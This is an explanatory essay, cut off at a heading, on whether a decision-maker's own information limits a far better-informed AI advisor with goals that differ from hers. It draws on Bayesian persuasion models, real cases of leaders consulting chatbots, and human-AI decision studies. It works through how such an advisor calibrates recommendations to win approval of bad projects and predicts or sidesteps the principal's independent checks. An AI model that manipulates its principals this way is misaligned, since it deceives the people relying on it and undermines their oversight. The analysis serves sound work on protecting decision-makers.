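# Does a decision-maker's own information still help against a far better-informed AI advisor?

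## What is the problem, and what counts as independent information?

In economists' standard description of advice, an advisor (the "sender") knows a fact that a decision-maker (the "receiver") needs in order to choose well, and the two may not want the same choice. The decision-maker has to work out how much to believe, given that the advisor picks its words to influence her choice. The usual examples of advisors are prosecutors, lobbyists and salespeople. An AI system that advises a minister or a president fits the same description, except that the gap in knowledge may be far wider and may include knowledge about the decision-maker herself. It is then unclear whether anything she finds out on her own still limits how far the advisor can steer her toward the choice it wants.

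Leaders already take advice from such systems. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, often asks ChatGPT for a second opinion, as Thanh Danh reported in *AI in government?* (2025). In December 2025, Donald Trump reportedly spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, during a meeting with Musk in the Oval Office, including about how Venezuelans might react if US forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok's answer was that many would welcome his downfall, according to AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). US forces seized Maduro weeks later, though no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The story comes from TIME magazine and relies on the account of an official who was in the room; there is no public record of the exchange, according to InternetUA's *Трамп консультувався з Grok перед операцією із захоплення Мадуро* (2026).

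In a sharply partisan letter to Trump, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) pointed out that Musk has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies. That is a fair reason to ask whom a privately owned chatbot serves, but it doesn't explain this answer well, since the answer if anything went against Musk's interests there.

A second case came closer to disaster. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report placed components for a nuclear weapons program on a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the US military prepared to intercept it (first reported for CNN by Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). An analyst had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which misidentified the material (Ynet, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, 2026). The analyst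 then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official report, a format commanders are used to trusting. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the document more closely and called off the operation (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). The account depends on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

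The chatbot was wrong, but nobody has suggested that it stood to gain from a raid. The harder problem is an advisor that makes no mistakes about the facts and still leans towards one decision.

### A minister, a project and an advisor that wants approval

Suppose a minister must approve or reject a project. The *state* is the fact that determines which action is right, here whether the project is good or bad. Her *prior belief*, before anyone advises her, is that the project is good with probability 0.3. Her *posterior belief* is what she believes after hearing a message. She calculates it with Bayes' rule, which weights the prior probability of each state by how likely the message was in that state. Wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting are equally bad for her, so she approves if her probability of "good" is above 0.5. We assume she also approves if it is exactly 0.5. Without advice, she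 rejects the project and is right 70% of the time.

The advisor knows the state and always wants approval. Here, "wants" means only that the advisor's messages work towards approval as though that were its aim, whether because of its training or its owner's interests.

How the minister should interpret a recommendation depends on whether anything constrains what the advisor says. Under *cheap talk*, the advisor can send any message, true or false, without penalty. If some message won approval, the advisor would send it for good and bad projects alike. Receiving it would therefore leave the minister's probability that the project is good at 0.3, so she continues to reject every project.

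Under *commitment*, the advisor must follow a known rule for turning what it knows into messages. Perhaps surprisingly, the advisor does much better when bound like this. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full results truthfully.

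Put the project in place of the defendant and the numbers carry over. The advisor should certainly recommend every good project, since holding one back loses an approval and makes its other recommendations less believable. Say that it also recommends a fraction x of the bad ones. When the minister hears a recommendation, her posterior belief that the project is good is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

The minister's belief that a recommended project is good stays at or above 0.5 as long as x is no more than 3/7. At x = 3/7, the advisor recommends all 30 good projects out of every hundred and 30 of the 70 bad ones, and the minister approves all 60. If x were any higher, her belief on hearing a recommendation would fall below 0.5 and she would approve none.

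No other rule gets more projects approved, however elaborate its messages. The minister approves a project only when it is at least as likely to be good as bad, so on average at least half of the projects she approves are good. Only 30 projects in a hundred are good, so she approves at most 60 on average.

Kamenica and Gentzkow get the same answer with a graphical method that also works for far more complicated cases. The graph of the advisor's payoff (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) against the minister's belief is flat at 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, then jumps to 1. A rule for sending messages splits the prior into several posterior beliefs, and Bayes' rule requires only that these average to the prior. In this case, the minister's belief ends at 0.5 with probability 60% and at 0 with probability 40%, which averages to 0.3. The advisor's highest possible average payoff is therefore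 the height, directly above the prior, of the highest straight line that joins two points of the graph. Here that line runs from belief 0 to belief 0.5, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

The picture also shows why persuasion works even on someone who understands what the advisor is doing. The minister rejects at every belief below 0.5, so the advisor loses nothing by lowering her belief from 0.3 to 0. Her possible beliefs must average to 0.3, so lowering her belief in some cases lets the advisor raise it to 0.5 in others, which is just enough for her to approve. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that two features of the solution hold well beyond this example: the decision-maker is certain she is right whenever she takes the action the advisor likes least, and she is effectively indifferent between two actions whenever she is left uncertain.

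| Outcomes per 100 projects | Approved | Good ones rejected | Bad ones approved | Minister right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister alone | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Cheap talk | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Commitment to tell the whole truth | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Commitment to the advisor's best rule | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

The last row shows manipulation in a sense, because the minister approves 60 projects knowing that only 30 of them can be good. But she is right exactly as often as before, since she now approves 30 bad projects where she used to reject 30 good ones. The advisor knows everything about every project, yet the minister neither gains nor loses from the advice.

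That second half holds for anyone who reasons by Bayes' rule and knows the advisor's rule. After any message, she can still do what she would have done without advice, and she switches only when another action is at least as good under her posterior belief. Since she never expects to lose by switching after any single message, she cannot lose on average over all of them. Individual decisions can still go worse than they would have without the advisor.

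She loses this protection if she is mistaken about the rule. Suppose she believes the advisor recommends 3/7 of bad projects, but it actually recommends all of them. She then approves every project and is right 30% of the time, far less often than if she had never asked.

So it matters whether anything like commitment holds for AI systems. A developer that fixes a model and opens it to the public achieves this in part, because the same system answers everyone and outsiders can test it on questions whose answers they already know. The answers can vary and still be consistent with commitment, since the 3/7 rule is also partly random. But developers alter their systems, sometimes with a purpose. For example, the House Judiciary Committee Democrats recalled that Musk had adjusted Grok to stop it from giving "politically correct" responses. And a minister who asks one question sees only one answer,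 from which she can learn very little about the rule behind it. Most real AI advice probably falls between commitment and cheap talk.

### What the decision-maker brings herself

So far the minister has had only her prior and the advisor's word to go on. A *private signal* is evidence she has about the state that did not come from the advisor, such as what an engineer who has visited the site tells her by telephone. Its accuracy is the probability that it points to the true state. The minister can easily mistake evidence that came from the advisor for a private signal.

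In October 2026, for example, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung answered critics with a post headed "I asked Gemini". He had asked the heads of two investigative agencies to attend cabinet meetings, and the critics objected that this would compromise the agencies' independence. The post gave an answer from Google's chatbot, in effect that the objection contradicted the Government Organization Act, which puts both agencies under the president's authority. Opposition politicians put their own questions to Gemini. Yi (2026) reports in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* that one received a warning that attendance could create an impression of compromised independence, and another was told that regular attendance was inappropriate. The lawmaker Na Kyung-won accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question." Lee's office replied that he had only been checking what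 the law says.

The office had a point about the text of the Act, which anyone who doubted Gemini could go and read. A statute's text is *ground truth*, a fact that a decision-maker can establish without relying on the advisor's word. But neither side had gained any evidence about whether the agency heads ought to attend. If a chatbot's answer follows the slant of the question regardless of the truth, that answer is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so by Bayes' rule it shouldn't change anyone's belief. In *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) has the same worry about leaders in general, that AI may end up "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". A leader who treats those assumptions as confirmation is counting her prior belief twice.

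Asking the same system again does not help much. The researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, cited in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026), note that chatbots can respond differently even to identical questions. Two answers may therefore differ by chance, and if they agree, the second is not independent confirmation because it comes from the same system.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom a Korean journalist asked about Lee's case, made two practical suggestions that could give a decision-maker independent information. The first, in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026), is to look up the sources a chatbot names and check whether they support its answer, bearing in mind that there is no reason to believe the output really came from them. This gives the reader some information she has verified herself, but a partial advisor may have named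 only accurate sources that favor its side. Bryson's second suggestion, made about academic work, is to try several independent models, preferably from different countries and knowledge bases. How much that adds depends on how separate the models are, since models trained on much the same text may well share the same mistake.

Suppose the minister has something better, the engineer's opinion, which is usually but not always right. It might help her in two different ways.

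Its *value as evidence* is how much it adds to what the advisor already knows about the state. In the example, the engineer adds nothing because the advisor already knows whether the project is good.

The *value as a check* of independent information is what it adds by changing what the advisor gains from saying. This can be positive even when its value as evidence is zero, because the minister has only the advisor's messages, not its knowledge. Under the 3/7 rule, a recommendation leaves her with a probability of exactly 0.5 that the project is good, so any doubt from the engineer makes her reject it. An advisor that expects such doubts has a reason to recommend fewer bad projects.

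The late scrutiny of the ship report was a check in the ordinary sense, in that it tested the chatbot's output against other information and caught an error. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the output would have been different if a check had been certain.

### Three ways of being better informed

"Far better informed" can mean several things, and a check may survive one of them and fail against another.

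The first is knowledge of the state. In the running example, the advisor knows everything about every project and wins approval 60% of the time, yet the minister is no worse off than before, provided that she knows the rule.

An advisor may also know how the decision-maker reasons: what she believed beforehand, how sure she must be before she acts, and how much a given message will change her belief. The figure of 3/7 follows from the minister's prior of 0.3 and her threshold of 0.5, and an advisor that had either of them wrong would do worse. A more cautious colleague, who approved only at 0.6, would follow the advisor's recommendations only if it recommended at most 2/7 of the bad projects. An advisor that assumed she had the minister's threshold and recommended 3/7 of them would raise her belief only to 0.5, so she would approve nothing.

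An advisor may also be able to predict what the decision-maker has seen or will check. In the example so far, the minister has no private signal to predict, but she would have one after speaking to the engineer. An advisor that can guess what the engineer told her can recommend bad projects only when his report was favourable. How well this works depends on the advisor's prediction accuracy, which is the probability that it guesses the signal correctly.

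Knowing the state does not automatically give an advisor this ability. An advisor could know everything about a bridge without knowing whom the minister had telephoned about it. Even the bridge's true condition would not show for certain what an engineer had said, because engineers are sometimes wrong. The advisor would need to learn about the minister, and people who consult chatbots do tell them about themselves. If Na Kyung-won was right about how Lee worded his question, the wording revealed the answer he was hoping for, though not necessarily what else he had read.

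## If the advisor already knows everything the decision-maker knows, is anything left to add?

An advisor that knows whether a project is good has nothing to learn about it from the engineer. The minister might still learn something from him, depending on what the advisor tells her and how far she can trust it.

When the decision-maker's information adds nothing to what the advisor already knows, philosophers say that the advisor's information *screens off* hers. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) gives the example of a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The prints are evidence of guilt because they suggest that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there, the prints add nothing. More generally, a fact C screens off evidence B for a conclusion A if B alone makes A more likely, P(A | B) > P(A), but makes no difference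 once C is known, P(A | B and C) = P(A | C).

Here A is "the project is good", B is the engineer's favorable opinion, and C is an honest report from an advisor that knows the state. After that report, the minister knows for certain whether the project is good. If the engineer disagrees with the report, he is mistaken.

The decision-maker's information can be redundant even if the advisor is uncertain about the state. Suppose the advisor estimates that a project is good with probability 0.8, using everything the minister knows, including the engineer's favorable opinion. If it calculated correctly and reports the figure honestly, she should believe 0.8 too. Raising her estimate because of the engineer's opinion would count that opinion twice.

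Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, covers the case where the advisor lacks information that the listener has. A weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that her listener has been seeding the clouds. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than her 5%. In Elga's terms, he then treats her as a *guru*, whereas someone who simply adopts her 5% treats her as an *expert*. If P′ stands for the advisor's probabilities and X for the listener's extra information, the listener's probability for a claim H should be P′(H) when he treats the advisor as an expert and P′(H | X) when he treats her as a guru. If the advisor already knows X, these two probabilities are equal.

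Both kinds of deference require trusting the advisor's judgment as well as its information, and Elga thinks complete trust is rarely reasonable. For example, someone who hears a forecaster predict that it will rain eggplants tomorrow should conclude that the forecaster has gone mad.

Weatherson is mainly concerned with a person's own judgments. Several views in philosophy seem to require that once someone has judged a question, the judgment screens off the evidence behind it. Weatherson argues that this can't be right, because a second judgment based on the first would then screen off the first, and so on until no evidence was left. Someone who knows that a basket holds two apples and two oranges has excellent grounds to believe that it holds four pieces of fruit, even if she has got simple sums wrong before. Something similar applies to an advisor's verdict. If an AI system has misread its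 record of the engineer's call, the minister can still learn something from the call, even though the system in a sense already knew about it.

An honest advisor with perfect judgment can also tell the decision-maker too little. A one-word recommendation to approve might reflect a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, and a favorable opinion from the engineer makes the higher figures more likely.

The engineer's opinion can add much more when the report may be dishonest. It would add nothing if the minister knew everything the advisor knows, but a recommendation under the 3/7 rule doesn't give her all of that knowledge. If the engineer's accuracy is q, his approval raises the minister's belief in a recommended project from 0.5 to q, and his disapproval lowers it to 1 − q. If the advisor kept to the same rule and she approved only the recommended projects that the engineer also liked, she would decide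 correctly on 40 + 60q projects in a hundred. That is 70, as before, if he does no better than chance, and 100 if he is never wrong. An advisor that knew about the engineer would probably change its rule, and his value as a check comes from that change.

### What doctors know that the AI doesn't

Real AI systems don't know everything, and the engineer may have noticed something that no system has on record. Comparing how often experts and AI are right won't show whether this happens, because an expert can have extra information and still do worse overall if she uses the rest of her information poorly.

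In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test that avoids this problem. They applied it to 3,617 emergency department patients with acute bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide which of these patients to admit. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates the risk from nine characteristics such as blood pressure and hemoglobin. The researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine and calculated how swapping their admission decisions would have changed the number of errors. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine characteristics, a swap should remove an error as often as it adds one.

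In most of the 1,000 pairs in one version of the test, swapping the two patients' decisions would have made no difference, because both had received the same decision or had the same outcome. A swap would have made things worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Yet the doctors' decisions matched what patients turned out to need only 55% of the time, compared with 79% for a rule of admitting everyone who scored above 7.

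The doctors may have known, for example, which patients took blood thinners. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them and a patient's records may not mention them. A doctor can ask the patient, but so could a better AI system. The test shows only that the doctors knew something beyond nine numbers, and it doesn't account for the possibility that admitting a patient affects what happens next.

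### Putting the two together

Extra information helps little if the decision-maker can't combine it with the advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI had been trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

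The clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to that standard, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them. But seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure.

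To find out why, the researchers fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds:

log-odds after advice = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds before advice).

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that she doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, b and d are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what it adds to what the radiologist has already seen. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

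Underweighting can't explain the harm by itself, since a person who underweights good advice still moves in the right direction. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a condition affects one patient in ten, and a radiologist reads an X-ray and puts the chance at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30%. She may have reason to lower her estimate, because the AI's estimate from the same image is lower than hers. If she treats the two readings as independent, she raises her estimate instead, because 30% is above the 10% base rate. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, though correct reasoning would have lowered them. A minister would make the same mistake if she treated the engineer's and the AI's opinions as independent when both relied on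 the same site survey.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, a hospital should give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and seldom to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction.

The pattern is similar outside radiology. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

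| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

One experiment in the set shows both patterns. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI. That is discouraging for a decision-maker with a far better-informed advisor, whose position is like that of the people judging hotel reviews. Still, those people did much better with the AI than without it. Handing over the decision entirely is also attractive only if the AI's goal matches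 the decision-maker's, and the minister's advisor would approve everything if left to decide alone.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the AI gave a plain recommendation instead of a probability, and people again gave it too little weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that informative advice can make decisions worse when people misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know.

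There is less agreement about the remedy. In an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, and the physician Eric Topol called for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a more hopeful result, from a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems beat either kind alone, because the two made different errors that tended to cancel out. So people's information seems to be worth having, at least in medicine, but they often waste it when they have to merge it with the AI's in their heads. It is less certain how much their information still adds, because the radiology AI dates from 2019 and current systems can take in far more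 than an image.

### Facts and aims

An AI system could learn much of what the doctors knew. The radiology AI lacked clinical histories mainly because privacy law and logistics make them hard to collect for training. The advantage of knowing such facts will probably shrink.

A decision-maker's aims still matter when the advisor has all of their information. The emergency doctors sent home only about 1% of the patients who needed care, while the rule that was right 79% of the time would have sent home 27% of them. But the doctors also admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% turned out to need it, which looks like poor judgment in accuracy figures that count every error the same. Which is better depends on how much worse it is to discharge someone in danger than to fill a bed needlessly, and knowing more about bleeding doesn't settle that.

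In the same way, the minister's threshold of 0.5 comes from her view that wrong approvals and wrong rejections are equally bad. An AI system might learn that she holds this view, but she still decides whether to apply or revise it. The philosophy paper *Deference done better* treats deferring to someone as preferring to make any decision with their opinions instead of one's own. A minister could defer to an AI in this sense, accept its figure of 0.55 for a project and still reject the project because she had become more cautious. She can't do that if the AI only tells her "approve", because it has already applied a threshold, which may not be hers.

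### Whether people keep looking

All of this assumes that the minister still gathers her own information. Phoning an engineer takes time, and she may not bother if she already has the advisor's answer.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model that choice in *Does AI Help or Harm?* Their decision-maker reasons by Bayes' rule and receives advice of known reliability from a source that isn't trying to steer her. She then decides how much more to find out. Information takes more effort to get the more it reduces her uncertainty, and she stops when learning more is no longer worth the effort. They judge the advice only by the quality of her final decision, as a patient or a taxpayer might, and ignore the effort it saves her.

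The result depends on the shape of a graph of average decision quality against the belief she holds when she starts her own inquiries. As in the prosecutor example, her possible beliefs after advice average to her prior. If the graph is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it, average quality is at least as high with advice as without it. If the graph is not convex, then for some prior belief, some advice with just two possible messages makes her decisions worse.

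With only two states the graph is always convex, so advice of this kind can't lower the average quality of the minister's decisions about good and bad projects. With three states, it can. Chen and colleagues imagine a treatment that is worth 3 to severe cases, who are 10% of patients, 1 to mild cases, who are 30%, and −3 to the remaining 60%, whom it harms. Without AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run tests, and her decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average. If an AI identifies every severe case perfectly, she treats those patients, but for the others the possible gain no longer justifies the cost of testing, so she neither tests nor treats them. Her decisions are now worth 0.300, a fall of 17.6%, because the mild cases go untreated. She is still better off overall, because she no longer bears the cost of testing, which was 0.244 per patient.

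Chen and colleagues prove that wherever harmful advice exists, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. Advice that reveals the state completely does no harm, because it leaves the doctor nothing to find out.

The evidence is mixed on whether people stop looking for information when they have an AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on an AI's suggestions without seeking more information. Chen and colleagues cite work by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggesting that AI predictions can lead people to put in less effort. But in the radiology experiment, doctors who saw the AI's predictions spent about 4% longer on each case.

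Advice can also give someone a reason to look further. Without an advisor, the minister would have no reason to phone an engineer whose accuracy was below 0.7, because even his approval would leave her belief in the project under 0.5. After a recommendation under the 3/7 rule, an engineer only slightly more accurate than a coin flip could change her decision, so she should call him if doing so takes little enough effort.

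## Can a weak private signal make a far better-informed advisor more truthful?

Suppose the minister phones the engineer about every project, and he is right 60% of the time, whether the project is good or bad. The advisor knows she makes these calls and how reliable he is, but not what he tells her. It still has to commit to a rule in advance.

On his own the engineer is no use to her. A favorable opinion raises her belief that a project is good from 0.3 to

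(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39,

and an unfavorable one lowers it to 0.22. She rejects the project either way and is right 70% of the time, as if she had never called.

The engineer's calls matter to the advisor, though. If the advisor kept to the 3/7 rule, the decision-maker would approve only the recommended projects that the engineer also likes, so approvals would fall from 60 to 30 in every hundred projects, 18 of them good and 12 bad.

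It can do better by making its recommendations more believable. If her belief after a recommendation is m, an unfavorable opinion changes it to

0.4m / (0.4m + 0.6(1 − m)),

which is 0.5 when m = 0.6. So she will approve over the engineer's objection as long as at least 60% of recommended projects are good. With 30 good projects to recommend, the advisor has room for 20 bad ones, or 2/7 of the 70. She approves all 50 recommended projects and rejects the rest. Her only mistakes are the 20 bad approvals, so she is right 80% of the time.

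The advisor could instead aim to persuade her only when the engineer is favorable. Only 40% of the recommended projects would then need to be good, so it could recommend 75 projects (30 good and 45 bad). But the engineer would favor only 18 of the good projects and 18 of the bad ones, so the advisor would get 36 approvals, fewer than the 50 it would get with the other strategy.

The engineer never changes the decision-maker's choice in this example. Without the advisor, she rejects the project whatever he says, and when the advisor recommends a project under the 2/7 rule, she approves it whatever he says. The whole gain from 70% to 80% comes from the advisor recommending fewer bad projects because it expects her to listen to the engineer. If it learned that she had stopped calling him, it could go back to recommending 3/7 of the bad projects.

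### The same minister without an engineer

For comparison, Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how much a person can gain from a misaligned AI advisor when she has no private signal. Their decision-maker guesses a string of facts, each 0 or 1, and wants to get as many right as possible, while the advisor wants her to guess 1 as often as possible. The minister would be in this position if she judged a batch of projects together after one message about all of them.

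If the facts are independent, she gains nothing over her prior, because the advisor can apply its single-project rule to each of them separately. If they are linked, as when several projects depend on the same demand forecast, the advisor's advice about one project may reveal something about the others. She can then gain, but Yachbes and Tardos prove that the advisor's best rule removes at most half of the errors she would have made alone, so she never gets more than 3/2 times as many facts right as she would alone. The best example they give has six linked facts and a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26.

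In their proof, a project scores one point if the minister decides it correctly and another if she approves it. A good project therefore scores 2 if approved and 0 if rejected, while a bad project scores 1 either way. If 30 of 100 projects are good, her correct decisions and her approvals can add up to at most 130. So if the advisor can guarantee itself some number of approvals, she can decide at most 130 minus that number correctly.

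The advisor can always get some bad projects approved. It draws an imaginary set of projects at random from the prior and shows it to the decision-maker beside the real set, without telling her which is which. Each set is equally likely to be the real one, so she approves every project that is good in either. If each project is good with probability 0.3, she approves 1 − 0.7² = 51% of them. The advisor's best rule must get at least as many approvals, so without a private signal she is right at most 79% of the time, however the projects are linked. With a private signal from an engineer who is right 60% of the time, she is right 80% of the time even when the projects aren't linked at all.

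### A better engineer can make her decisions worse

A more accurate engineer keeps the advisor more honest, but only up to a point. If the engineer's accuracy is q, at least a share q of recommended projects must be good for the minister to approve one over his objection, so the advisor can get 30/q projects in a hundred approved. At q = 0.70, that is about 43 projects, of which 13 are bad. The minister is then right 87% of the time, but at q = 0.75 she is right only 75% of the time.

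The advisor has a limited number of good projects and can use them to win approvals in two ways. If it wants approval whatever the engineer's own view, a share q of the projects it puts forward must be good, so each good project supports 1/q approvals. If it settles for approval only when his view is favorable, the share need only be 1 − q, so each good project supports a group of 1/(1 − q). The engineer likes a fraction 2q(1 − q) of that group, counting the good projects he gets right and the bad ones he gets wrong, which gives 2q approvals for each good project. The two methods are equally productive when 1/q = 2q, or q = 1/√2, about 0.707.

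Above that point, the advisor mostly lets the minister follow the engineer. At q = 0.75, the engineer's favorable opinion is enough to win approval for a project from a group that is only 25% good. Since 30% of all projects are good, the advisor can put some of the good ones in a separate group. Out of 100 projects, it picks 10, three-quarters of them good, and recommends them so strongly that the minister approves them all. It is noncommittal about the other 90, and she approves the 34 or so that the engineer likes. The advisor gets almost 44 approvals this way, compared with 40 if it had kept trying to overcome the engineer's objections. The minister is right about 75% of the projects in each group, the same as with the engineer and no advisor. She would have been right 90% of the time if the advisor had kept trying to overcome his objections.

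| Engineer's accuracy | Approved, per 100 | Bad ones approved | Good ones rejected | Minister right | Right with engineer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 70 |
| 0.70 | 42.9 | 12.9 | 0 | 87.1 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 43.8 | 19.4 | 5.6 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.80 | 43.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.90 | 38.5 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 90 | 90 |

An engineer who is right 80% of the time helps the decision-maker no more than one who is right 60% of the time. To do better than she could with any engineer who is right less than 70.7% of the time, she would need one who is right about 88% of the time.

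In *Optimal information disclosure*, Kolotilin (2018) found this switch in an example where a school chooses how to grade its students and an employer interviews them. Only a fifth of the students are worth hiring. When interviews are fairly unreliable, the school inflates grades moderately, so that a good grade gets a student hired even after a bad interview. Once interviews are more than about 71% accurate, the school inflates grades so much that a good grade works only after a good interview, and the employer's expected gain from hiring drops to zero. Kolotilin suggests that employers may therefore benefit from unreliable interviews.

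Kolotilin's *Essays on Strategic Communication* (2012), which gives an earlier account of the example, attributes the effect to polarization. A more accurate interview widens the gap between the beliefs of an employer who has seen a good interview and those of an employer who has seen a bad one. Eventually the gap is so wide that persuading both is no longer worthwhile.

The fall can happen only because the advisor can't see the signal. *Experimental design to persuade* (Kolotilin, 2015) gives the conditions under which each side gains from better information when everything the decision-maker learns herself is public. An early version in the thesis uses the example of a drug company that must run certain tests for a regulator and may design the rest itself. The regulator gains if the required tests raise its average estimate of a drug's value or spread its estimates further apart, and more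 precise tests spread them further apart. The company's best design leaves the regulator exactly as well off as it would be with the required tests alone, and someone deciding alone never loses from better information. Better public tests therefore never hurt the regulator or help the company.

A hidden signal can give the minister more than that. With the 60% engineer she is right 80% of the time, compared with 70% on her own information. But she keeps the extra ten points only while the advisor finds it worthwhile to persuade her when her signal makes her doubtful as well as when it makes her hopeful. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that better outside information can also lead advisors to reveal less, and leave the decision-maker worse off, in some games where advisors don't commit to a disclosure rule beforehand.

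The switch is less abrupt when projects vary in quality instead of being simply good or bad. In *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure* (Guo and Shmaya, 2017), a theorist wants his department to hire a candidate whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chair gains from hiring only if the candidate's quality is above 3/4. If she had no information of her own, the theorist would reveal only whether the quality was above 1/2. Candidates above 1/2 average 3/4, so she would expect to gain nothing by hiring one.

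Suppose instead that the chair has formed her own impression, which is more likely to be favorable the better the candidate is. The theorist now does best to describe candidates with quality around 3/4 as solid, and she hires them whatever her impression. He puts those somewhat better or somewhat worse into a single category, "creative but risky", and she hires from it only if her impression is favorable. He combines these two groups because a chair with a poor impression thinks very good candidates are unlikely, so the prospect of getting one would do little to persuade her, while a chair with a favorable impression thinks very bad ones are unlikely, so she tolerates a few. Her own information therefore decides the cases where it is most informative, and she gains from hiring the solid candidates.

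### What if the advisor doesn't know how good the engineer is?

So far we have assumed that the advisor knows exactly how accurate the engineer is, but the minister would benefit from keeping this secret. Suppose the engineer is right 90% of the time but the advisor believes the figure is 70%. It recommends the 30 good projects and about 13 bad ones, expecting her to approve them all. If she knows how the advisor chooses its recommendations, she approves only those that the engineer also likes, and her decisions are right about 96% of the time. If the advisor had known the engineer's true accuracy, she would have been right only 90% of the time.

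*Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Hu and Weng, 2018) studies an advisor that knows even less, with no idea what private information the decision-maker might have. It judges every rule by the worst result that any such information could produce, and its best choice is to reveal everything. The minister may already know the truth about each project, in which case no rule can win more than 30 approvals in a hundred. Telling the whole truth guarantees 30 whatever she knows, so no other rule can have a better worst case.

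This depends heavily on the advisor's caution. If it cared about average approvals and had even a rough guess about the engineer, it would usually gain by shading the truth. It is also odd to assume that an advisor far better informed about everything else knows nothing about the engineer. Hu and Weng also show that the effect disappears when the advisor's ignorance is slight. If the advisor is sure that the decision-maker's private information will move her belief only a little from the prior, it does almost as well as if she had none. The 3/7 rule would fail, but the advisor could make up for that by recommending slightly fewer bad projects. For example, if the engineer could move her belief only to somewhere between 0.28 and 0.32, the advisor could recommend 7/18 of the bad projects, which is just few enough to persuade her at 0.28, and be certain of 57 approvals instead of 60.

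An advisor might also ask her what the engineer said. Guo and Shmaya find that the advisor gains nothing by asking, even if it can give her different information depending on her answer, because she can misreport. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) reaches the same result in a model where the decision-maker's secret is how much she stands to lose by acting. That result holds when she has only two actions to choose from, but it can fail when she has more. According to Kolotilin's thesis, if she holds documents that prove what she knows, the advisor can get her to show them without giving up anything in return, and she loses the benefit of having kept them private.

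### When nothing binds the advisor to a rule

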